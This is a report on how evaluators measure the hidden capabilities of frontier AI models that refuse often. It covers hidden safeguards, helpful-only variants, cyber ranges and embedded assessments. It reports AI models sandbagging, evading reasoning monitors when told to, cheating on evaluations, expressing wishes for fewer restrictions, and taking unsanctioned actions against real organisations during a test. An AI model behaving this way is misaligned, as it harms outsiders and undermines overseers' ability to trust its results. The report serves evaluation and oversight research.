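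In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined whether the two kinds of refusal arise in the same way inside a model. They built 213 sets of four prompts. Each set contains a question about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, a request for something real but sensitive, and two lightly edited versions that the model can safely answer. All four prompts share a topic and format, so differences in the model's activations should mostly reflect the reason for refusing.

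The researchers used three small open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and a second version of each that they had trained to decline for both reasons. For each reason, they calculated how the activations change when the model is about to decline:

*d* = average of (*h*<sub>declined</sub> − *h*<sub>answered</sub>)

Here *h* is the activations at the end of the prompt, and the average covers all 213 sets. The result, *d*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Son and colleagues compared the directions for ignorance and safety using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At the layer where the two were most similar, the value was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. Ignorance and safety concerns therefore shift a model's activations in much the same way.

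Safety refusals and admissions of ignorance overlap only partly. Son and colleagues trained a simple detector to distinguish safety refusals from answerable prompts, then tried it on admissions of ignorance, where it was right 80–86% of the time. A detector trained on admissions of ignorance was right only 58–63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give about 50%. The two kinds of reply differed most clearly in the model's later layers, where admissions of ignorance matched features related to uncertainty and safety refusals matched features related to safety and policy. Son and colleagues concluded that the model first commits to declining and only later represents the specific reason.

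This suggests that someone with access to a model's activations could sometimes tell why it declined. Outside testers of Astra or Fable 5 don't have that access. Even if they did, the activations might not explain a refusal, because a separate classifier can block a request that the model was about to answer.

The results may also look cleaner than real cases would, because Son and colleagues kept only the sets in which all six models declined and answered as intended, which removed the ambiguous ones. Their models were far smaller than Astra or Fable 5. Their test of ignorance used questions with no available answer, and being unable to answer those is different from lacking a skill. A model can recognise that a person is fictional, but it may have to try writing a working exploit before it knows whether it can.

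Training a model to refuse can also affect how it answers harmless questions. When Son and colleagues taught models to refuse unsafe requests and then to admit ignorance, the models did substantially worse on general tests and factual questions. Reversing the order largely avoided this. Son and colleagues suspect that the safety training gave the models a general tendency to avoid answering. If so, a low score on harmless questions could partly reflect that tendency rather than lost knowledge.

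Testers should record "I don't know" replies separately from safety refusals. An "I don't know" reply is fallible evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge, and testers lose that evidence if they count the two kinds of reply together.

### Answers weakened without notice

When a model refuses, a tester at least knows that a result is missing. Fable 5's first safeguard on frontier AI development weakened answers without notice to the user, so testers had no such warning.

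Suppose a model would normally solve 70 of 100 tasks that involve training language models. A hidden safeguard affects 50 of them and cuts the success rate on those from 70% to 30%. The model scores 50% with no recorded refusals. If the safeguard had openly refused those 50 tasks, the tester would have known that the true score was between 35% and 85%. With the hidden safeguard, the tester sees only a score of 50%, which is 20 points too low.

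Anthropic estimated that the safeguard affected very little traffic, so it probably made little difference to general benchmarks. It could have affected results on a benchmark of AI research tasks much more. Testers who ran such a benchmark on Fable 5 in the first days after launch should repeat it before treating a poor result as the limit of the model's ability.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it needs time to make one robust. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false alarms. After the protests in June, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible and promised that the API would return a reason for each refusal.

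That explanation is also a reason to be cautious about visible refusals. If developers broaden visible safeguards so that users can't find ways around them, the safeguards would block more harmless requests, and a refusal would be even weaker evidence that the request was dangerous.

Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Dropping them would let testers measure the model's skill at AI development directly. With visible fallback, testers can only identify the affected answers and set them aside.

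A model might also deliberately underperform during a test, in which case its poor answers would look like a lack of ability.

### How much should a refusal change your mind?

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that a new model can build working exploits, which is the same as odds of 3 to 2. The researcher asks it to build one, and it refuses. How much the estimate should change depends on how often able and unable models would refuse that request:

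odds after the refusal = odds before × (refusal rate of able models ÷ refusal rate of unable models)

The table applies this formula to three invented cases.

| Situation | Able models refuse | Unable models refuse | Chance that the model is able, after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks the whole subject | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Developers block more when a model is able | 90% | 60% | 69% |
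| Unable models often decline because they don't know how | 60% | 90% | 50% |

If able and unable models refuse at the same rate, a refusal leaves the odds at 3 to 2, and the researcher learns nothing about the model's ability. In the other two cases the rates differ quite a lot, but the estimated chance that the model is able still moves by only about 10 percentage points.

More refusals don't necessarily add more evidence. If one filter blocks a whole subject, the first refusal makes the rest predictable, so they add almost nothing. In this example, if developers block more when a model is able, each refusal appears to multiply the odds that the model is able by 1.5. A researcher who mistakenly treated 20 refusals from one filter as independent would multiply the odds by about 3,300 and become almost certain that the model was able. Astra's refusal of every task on RemoteExploitBench should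 count as roughly one piece of evidence, however many tasks the benchmark has.

A completed task is far more informative than a refusal. If able models succeed on half of the tasks they attempt and unable models on 1%, a single success multiplies the odds that the model is able by 50. The researcher's odds would rise from 3:2 to 75:1, a probability of almost 99%.

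## How do evaluators measure what lies behind the refusals?

To measure the underlying capability of a refusal-heavy model, evaluators usually ask its developer to remove the refusals. The developer can switch off the safeguard classifiers for a particular tester or supply a helpful-only model, trained or adjusted to comply with every request.

Switching off the classifiers leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the results apply to the model on sale. But the model keeps any refusals it learned in training, and these can block nearly as much as the classifiers do, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol.

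A helpful-only model should attempt almost everything, but its weights differ from those of the model that refuses, and the extra training may have changed its skills as well as how often it refuses. The developer also has to switch off the classifiers, because they would block a helpful-only model's answers too. Neither change adds knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data, so a model may still fail a task because it never learned the material.

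Safeguards can also protect outsiders while a test is running. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, accounted for the other two. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, hadn't explicitly told them what they must not do there. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised outside testers of GPT-6 Astra guidance and security measures.

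### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest cybersecurity test, which it ran without internet access. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps.

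UK AISI planted a route to the target in its earlier ranges, but not in this one. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, based on another outlet's summary, that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route either.

Help Net Security describes a network with three separately administered parts, for corporate, management and research systems. Its defences included single sign-on, a workstation reserved for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitored each machine for attacks. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. It had to recover the hash of the research administrator's password, which an attacker could reuse to control the research part of the network. UK AISI gave the models this goal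 but no hints. The models ran without their cybersecurity safeguards.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

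The perfect scores leave some doubt about reliability. A model that succeeds on only 78% of runs would still succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. The scores also can't show which Astra model is more reliable, although the newer one was clearly faster and cheaper.

UK AISI misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal services directly from their starting machine instead of having to take over other computers first. UK AISI called this "a position of assumed compromise", meaning that the models began as if they were already inside the network, though without any passwords. The result therefore doesn't show that they could have broken in from outside. UK AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version. If Sol had the same advantage, the mistake can't explain why the Astra models succeeded where Sol failed.

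The network was also easier to attack than a well-run real one in some ways. No security staff were watching it. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, was off because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Most organisations now use cloud services, which the network didn't have, so the result may not apply to those organisations.

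Other limits of the test probably made the models look weaker than they are. UK AISI noted that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, and it treats the current results as a minimum. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

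### Irregular's tests of Astra

Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware. In its FrontierCyber suite, the model gets a goal that Irregular can verify, such as running code on a device, and the targets contain no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 challenges, or 38%, compared with 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also reports results by difficulty and for two other suites. CyScenarioBench tests long, multi-stage attacks, while the Atomic Challenges test single skills.

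| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty labels are Irregular's predictions, and they don't fit these models well. Both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Neither solved an Elite challenge, so FrontierCyber can still measure further progress, whereas Astra has already reached the maximum on two of the three Atomic skills.

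The evasion score barely changed, although Astra improved a great deal at most other things. Zero Energy had no security staff to evade, so it couldn't test this skill properly. The two tests give good evidence that Astra can find and use flaws, but little evidence that it could do so without alert defenders noticing.

Some of the individual successes also need qualifying. Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally confines such code. A real attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

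Irregular doesn't say which safeguards were active. The public version of Astra refuses to create exploits, and Astra created several in these tests, so Irregular almost certainly tested a less restricted version. If that version still refused some challenges, Irregular would have counted them as unsolved, and 38% would understate Astra's underlying capability.

### Models that anyone can download

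Evaluators don't need a developer's help to test an open-weight model without refusals, because anyone who downloads the weights can change them. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much danger refusals were hiding in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They tested each model as released and again after removing its refusals. They used two methods to remove the refusals, retraining the model and editing its weights directly.

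A direct test would ask for dangerous help and have experts check the answers, but no such benchmark existed, and publishing one could itself help attackers. Dombrowski and colleagues instead multiplied two separate results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on related knowledge questions × share of dangerous requests answered

The knowledge questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves. The researchers counted the option the model rated most probable of the four as its answer, so they got one even when the model would have refused in writing. To measure compliance, they wrote a new set of dangerous requests and had another model judge whether each reply complied. The "safety gap" is the difference in effective dangerous capability before and after removing the refusals.

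On biology, the original Llama models mostly answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. With their refusals removed, they answered up to 95%. Their accuracy on the knowledge questions hardly changed, which suggests that safety training had taught them to withhold knowledge without removing it. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest. A model with 85% accuracy scores 0.03 if it answers 4% of dangerous requests and 0.77 if it answers 90%.

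The gap therefore widened as the models got larger. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so someone who tested only the released versions would have concluded that larger models were no more dangerous than smaller ones.

The trend is more reliable than the scores themselves. A model that guessed every answer would get 25% of the questions right. If it also answered 95% of the dangerous requests, it would score 0.24 without knowing anything. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may be worse at real dangerous tasks than at related exam questions. They studied only two families of models, with fairly basic safeguards.

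UK AISI has since studied a different safeguard, which keeps dangerous material out of a model's training data. In October 2026, it reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that further training could undo the protection. A test that removes only refusals would miss that risk. UK AISI has also compared the cyber skills of open and closed models, and found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That comparison measures how far open models lag behind closed ones, but not how much capability their refusals conceal.

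### Side effects of training a model to comply

Removing refusals can damage a model. When Dombrowski and colleagues retrained models to comply, answer quality on harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the weights directly caused almost no loss. Multiple-choice scores did not show the damage, so an evaluator who checked only those would have thought the retrained models were as good as the originals.

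Retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to the test. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI used for internal evaluations, recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject. Further training on harmless data made this worse.

In 2026, researchers compared helpful-only versions of several Claude and Qwen models with the standard versions and found more problems of this kind. Some expressed a wish for fewer restrictions or, in the worst case, for world domination. Most agreed with users who described delusions. Two of the problems matter especially for measuring ability, because they lower scores:

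- The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests.
- The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly on simple arithmetic more often than the standard version did. This happened when the researchers gave it a goal and let it learn that a high score would get in the way of that goal.

The researchers then trained their own helpful-only models. Rewarding a model for complying with harmful requests produced many of the same faults, while the same amount of training on harmless data did not. The researchers got better results when they also taught the model a consistent character from a written description. Those models were more coherent and less likely to express regret after complying, but they still often agreed with deluded users, and one version of the method made deliberate underperformance more common. Even with better training, then,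 an evaluator can't assume that a helpful-only model will try its best.

Evaluators can check whether the helpful-only version has lost ability by giving it and the refusing version the same harmless tasks. If the helpful-only version does clearly worse, its results on dangerous tasks will probably understate the model's ability too. Evaluators should also count how often the helpful-only version refuses, since it may still turn down some requests.

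Another remedy is to run the real test on both versions and use the higher score, as OpenAI did for Astra's biology tests. This slightly exaggerates ability, because chance will sometimes raise one of the scores, but in a safety test overestimating ability is less dangerous than underestimating it.

### Testing a version that nobody will use

Evaluators often test a model before its release, when their findings can still affect whether the developer releases it. The developer may keep changing the model after the tests.

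OpenAI's o1 is the best-known case. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024) that much of the system card described an earlier version of the model. The card had puzzled readers because o1 seemed to do worse than its preview version on several tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that "some of these benchmarks were not run on the release version of o1". He added that the tests of dangerous capabilities had used an earlier version that was worse at following instructions, and that they were meant more to certify safety than to show the model's strengths.

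That defence is weak, because testing a less capable version can't show that a more capable one is safe. Mowshowitz also pointed out that readers couldn't tell which results applied to the released model or to o1 pro, a more powerful version. He asked OpenAI but had received no substantive answer by the time he published.

The same question arises on a smaller scale with Zero Energy. According to Diario TI, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month. A few days is little time to change a model's skills much. Its refusals could change more in that time, but this would matter less for a test without safeguards.

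Labelling every result with a date and an exact version name would prevent much of the confusion. OpenAI warns in Astra's system card that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch, so two scores labelled "GPT-5.6 Sol" may describe different models. Developers could also repeat a small part of the test on the released version. If the scores match, the earlier results probably still hold; otherwise, evaluators should repeat the whole test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from CSIS, an American think tank, recommends that government agencies buying frontier models require a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially.

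### Weak elicitation

A model without refusals can still score far below its ability if the evaluators give it poor tools, too little time or only one attempt. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, collected examples from several developers:

- Meta reported low scores on some cybersecurity tests. Other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.
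- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, and got about 0.72.
- Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24 on a set of AI research tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6.

In the last example, the difference between the two testers was ten times the difference between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman chose these cases because they were bad, so they don't show how common such errors are. He also notes that Meta's model didn't turn out to be dangerous. Meta's test was no evidence of that, though, because a dangerous model might have scored just as low.

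A model that solves a task in 10% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. The higher figure is the better guide to risk when the user can tell which attempt succeeded, as an attacker usually can with an exploit. It's a worse guide for tasks where the user can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Limits on time and computing have a similar effect. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 70 million would have cut off about half of its successful runs. A limit of 24 hours would have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs. Evaluators who had set those limits might have described both models as unreliable. UK AISI found that raising such limits also changes how fast AI seems to be improving, so keeping an old limit can hide recent progress.

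Evaluators can deal with much of this by reporting scores at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, they haven't found the model's limit. They can also read the records of failed runs. When METR did this for o1, it judged that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, for example because the model had misused the tools. Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 tasks and 42 of those failures are spurious. Its score is 40%, but fixing the faults might raise it to 82%.

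Reading the records can also reveal scores that are too high. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a leaked answer or exploits a fault in the scoring hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to measure.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to find. OpenAI uses monitors to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade these monitors, the model could underperform without being detected. Reasoning that looks clean is therefore weak evidence that a model tried its best, though the result doesn't show that Astra would sandbag without being told to.

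The problem may be getting worse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also by Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested. Some of its biology scores were also slightly lower, and Mowshowitz worries that sandbagging might be why. A small drop could just as easily be chance. UK AISI has compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging in a controlled exercise, but for now a surprisingly low score from a capable model is a reason to test again with different methods.

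Outsiders can judge elicitation only if developers describe it. Stein-Perlman asks companies to explain how they interpret their results and what result would change their minds. A company that states in advance what score it would consider dangerous can't easily explain that score away.

### What the public can obtain

A result without safeguards doesn't show what an ordinary customer can get. CyberScoop quotes UK AISI as saying that the institute's own test conditions "do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public". According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by saying that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and that users need separate verification for its cybersecurity functions.

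The obvious remedy is to report results with safeguards as well, as Bowen and colleagues proposed. UK AISI did much the same for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute tested how well the model could attack simulated networks and separately examined OpenAI's defences against misuse. In the network tests, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step intrusion in 2 of 10 attempts.

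Even together, the two results don't account for who is using the model. An expert may gain little from a model that would help a novice a great deal, or the reverse. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts and organisations can each achieve with and without a model. Zero Energy measured only what the models could do alone, so it can't show how much they would help a human attacker.

The gap between what a model can do and what the public can obtain may also be temporary. Haigh, citing UK AISI, estimated that open-weight models were four to six months behind the leading closed ones and expected them to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027.

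## How do evaluators deal with models they cannot freely use?

UK AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards because OpenAI supplied a version without them. Most evaluators can't count on such help. Some can use a model only on terms that would spoil their test. Others need the developer's approval to run the model at all, and they usually can't run an unreleased model on any terms. Evaluators have responded by refusing to test, joining trusted access programmes, studying what the developer publishes, or working inside the company.

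### Declining the developer's terms

In June 2026, ARC Prize ran Claude Fable 5 on puzzles that anyone can download. ARC Prize held back the puzzles it uses for verified scores, because Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days.

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes public tasks, a "semi-private" set for verified scores, and a private set shown only to a few trusted parties. Testing a commercial model on the semi-private set requires sending the tasks to the developer's servers, so ARC Prize makes every developer agree to keep no data. ARC Prize concedes that some tasks may leak anyway, which is why it calls the set semi-private. It also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year, so that older tasks matter less.

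ARC Prize had reason to refuse even though Anthropic had promised not to train on the data it kept. The promise doesn't protect the tasks from a security breach, and ARC Prize can't check that Anthropic keeps it. Leaked tasks would inflate the scores of later models, so the foundation was weighing one result for Fable 5 against the reliability of its future results. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a general problem in which developers want to protect their systems from evaluators, and evaluators have their own reasons for privacy, such as keeping test questions secret.

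Public tasks can still give a rough estimate of how a model would score on hidden ones. When outside teams submit their own systems, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. A public score of 88% on ARC-AGI-2 would therefore suggest a semi-private score of roughly 85–91%, provided the model hadn't learned the public tasks during training. ARC Prize uses hidden tasks because it can't assume that a model hasn't learned the public ones.

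ARC Prize probably did publish verified results for Fable 5 later. Its *Results* page now lists the model at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The table doesn't name the set of tasks, but its figures for Claude Opus 5 match the verified scores in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The date beside Fable 5, 9 June, is its launch date and probably not the test date. The page doesn't explain how ARC Prize and Anthropic settled their disagreement, but given the foundation's policy, Anthropic probably agreed to delete the test data.

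Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 still have no score on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version. Fable 5.2, which ARC Prize lists under 9 November, scored 97.72%. The missing scores could have several causes besides data retention. For example, ARC Prize won't spend more than $10,000 on a run, and it had so little time with Opus 5 that it ran ARC-AGI-3 at only one of two effort settings. Readers can't reliably estimate the missing scores from those of other models, because GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on the same test in July and GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September.

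An evaluator that declines to test a model learns nothing about its ability. But declining can keep benchmark questions private, and it may persuade a developer that wants a verified score to change its terms. Evaluators whose questions are already public have less reason to decline.

### Testing through trusted access

Evaluators in a trusted access programme can run a restricted model on tests they designed. Vals AI did this in November 2026 with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a version of an OpenAI model for approved users, and compared it with an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

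Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report by WIRED, describes two tests on simulated company networks. In one, the models had to get into a corporate network through a public website. In the harder test, they had to break into one company's network and use it to reach another's. Vals AI counted how many objectives each model met along the way.

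| | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Average over both tests | About 81% | 73% |
| Harder test | 27 of 31 objectives (87%) | 21 of 31 objectives (68%) |
| Other test, calculated from the rows above | About 75% | About 78% |
| Cost of one attempt | $17–46 | $2–3 |

The calculated row relies on The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, which describes the overall figures as averages over the two tests. If both tests had equal weight, DeepSeek did slightly better on the first test, which fits Mediafax's statement that DeepSeek matched or narrowly beat the OpenAI model on some tasks. But equal weighting would also mean that Sol met a larger share of objectives on the harder test, which is odd. Vals AI may have weighted the tests differently, or the counts for the harder test may come from a single run.

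The gap of 8 percentage points is also less precise than it looks, because the objectives probably depend on one another. A model that never gets into the first company can't reach the second, so one early mistake could make a model miss many objectives. The 31 objectives therefore provide much less evidence than 31 separate tasks would.

The Geek misleadingly calls Daybreak OpenAI's most advanced cybersecurity model. Vals AI tested GPT-6 Sol, not the specialised GPT-6 Cyber, so the comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek is close to OpenAI's best model.

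Some of the missing 19% could be refusals, because the previous Sol model declined nearly all of OpenAI's advanced cyber requests even under Daybreak Blue. Vals AI's score is good evidence of what an approved user can get from the model, and a lower bound on what the model could do with better elicitation and no refusals.

Nikil Ravi, a researcher at Vals AI, concluded that open models are starting to catch up with the best closed models in trusted access programmes. Writing for Epoch AI, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open model on Epoch's index of cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had 6–7 months earlier. The findings are compatible, because a model half a year behind can score close to the leading model on a test that both mostly pass.

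The difference in cost may matter more to an attacker than the difference in score. One attempt with Sol costs as much as about 6 to 23 attempts with DeepSeek. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked might prefer the cheaper model even if it fails more often. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals AI, pointed out that low prices also help companies test their own defences.

Trusted access is much better than relying on a developer's own scores, because the tester chooses the tasks and sees the failures. But it doesn't solve ARC Prize's problem, because Daybreak users must accept monitoring, and an evaluator with secret questions might not want to send them through the programme. Readers without access can't repeat the test and can only check it against other results, such as Epoch's.

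### Judging a model by its published outputs

Outsiders can sometimes study what an unreleased model has produced. For example, OpenAI has published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it has not released. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because a mathematician can check a proof without using the model that wrote it. A correct, new proof shows that the model, with whatever help it had, solved that problem at least once.

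The 722 published manuscripts don't show how often the model succeeds. Even if all of them are correct, the model's success rate would be 72% if OpenAI gave it 1,000 problems and 0.7% if OpenAI gave it 100,000. OpenAI decides which manuscripts to release, so the published set would look the same in both cases.

The same difficulty arises when a company has a model attempt a single problem many times. If the company can reliably recognise a correct proof, it can keep trying until it gets one, and even a model that succeeds in only 1% of attempts would almost certainly produce one within 500. The proof is still real mathematics, but a customer who asked that model once would have only a 1% chance of getting it.

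To estimate a success rate, readers would need the full list of problems, including the failures, and the number of attempts at each. They would also need to know how much help people gave the model. A mathematician who suggests the main idea and leaves the model to work out the details tests a different skill from one who only states the problem.

Selection also affects what readers can infer from the subjects of the published proofs. If most of the proofs come from one branch of mathematics, the model may be strongest there, or OpenAI may have tried more problems in it. If a subject is missing, that is very weak evidence that the model is bad at it.

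Despite these limits, one success can settle a narrow question. If a model really produced one correct proof of a certain kind of theorem, the claim that no AI model can prove such theorems is false. For a dangerous ability, one success may be enough to justify precautions, even if nobody yet knows how reliable or expensive the method is.

### Judging a model by its effects

Evaluators can also look at what changes for people who get a restricted model. According to a social media post reproduced by Mediafax, a study of Claude Mythos Preview compared 13 large American firms that had the model with 267 Chinese technology firms that couldn't use it.

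According to the post, the firms with access disclosed about 120% more software flaws, or roughly 36 more per firm each month on a base of 29. The number found by the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month to 32. Some outside researchers who had searched these firms' software for flaws to earn rewards moved on to other companies' products.

The estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. Measured against 26 large firms from outside China, the increase was only about 40%. The Chinese firms may have been a poor guide to what would have happened to the American ones without the model. Anthropic also chose which firms got access and may have picked ones that were ready to make good use of it. The study counts only the flaws that firms disclosed, so a change in how they disclose flaws could look like a change in how many they find.

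Studies like this can show whether a model is useful in practice, which a benchmark may not. They are less suited to measuring the model itself, because the results also depend on the firms' staff, budgets and software. Still, outsiders can do the analysis without running the model, and the developer can't easily hide the result if the flaws are on the public record.

### What perplexity measures

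Developers can also release measurements of models that outsiders can't run. In November 2026, OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz welcomed as "an excellent sign".

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, or small piece of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate perplexity, a tester takes a text that already exists and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually appeared:

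perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position *i*. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

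Perplexity is an attractive measure for studying refusal-heavy models because it gives the model no request to refuse. The tester only reads off the probabilities the model assigns to an existing text. Perplexity also averages over the whole text, so a developer can't improve the figure by publishing only the successes, as it could with proofs, though the developer can still choose a text on which the model scores well.

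To compare models fairly, the tester must have them predict the same text and adjust for differences in how they divide it into tokens. A model that splits words into many short pieces will often predict each piece more accurately, even if it is no better at predicting the text as a whole. A model that was trained on the text also has an unfair advantage over one that wasn't.

Perplexity is also only loosely related to the abilities most people care about. If a developer's new model has a perplexity of 3.2 and the old one had 4, the typical probability given to the correct token has risen from 25% to about 31%. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't show whether the new model can build an exploit or design a protein. Much of a modern model's skill at long tasks comes from later training that rewards success. That training can make a model much better at solving problems without improving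 its predictions of ordinary text, and may even make those predictions worse.

A series of perplexity figures is most useful for tracking the pace of progress in the early part of training, where models learn to predict text. If the figures start to fall much faster, outsiders have a reason to ask what changed, even when the developer hasn't released the newest model. But they have to trust that the developer calculated the figures correctly and included all the relevant models, which someone inside the company could check.

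### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer with access to internal models, records or staff. OpenAI's older approach gave outsiders a narrower role. The company's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as tests of frontier models that confirm or add evidence to safety claims.

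*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that outside assessments should go further than testing models through external interfaces. It notes that outside evaluators had mostly worked this way before a model's release, while many of the risks depend on how developers use and control models internally. An outsider with only an interface can't find out, for example, whether a company monitors the agents that work on its own computers.

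Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argued in May that evaluators need deeper access to models, including their inner workings, because a model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Embedded assessors could also help when a developer needs to keep information secret. Apollo Research proposes that an independent group review the developer's confidential material and publish only the conclusion. This would make the developer's claim more credible without revealing the material. Apollo also argues that outside groups can apply what they learn at one developer to others, as long as such reviews become normal across the industry.

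Readers can't check the confidential evidence themselves, so they have to trust the assessor. It therefore matters who chooses the assessor, what the assessor may see, and who decides what the assessor can publish.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

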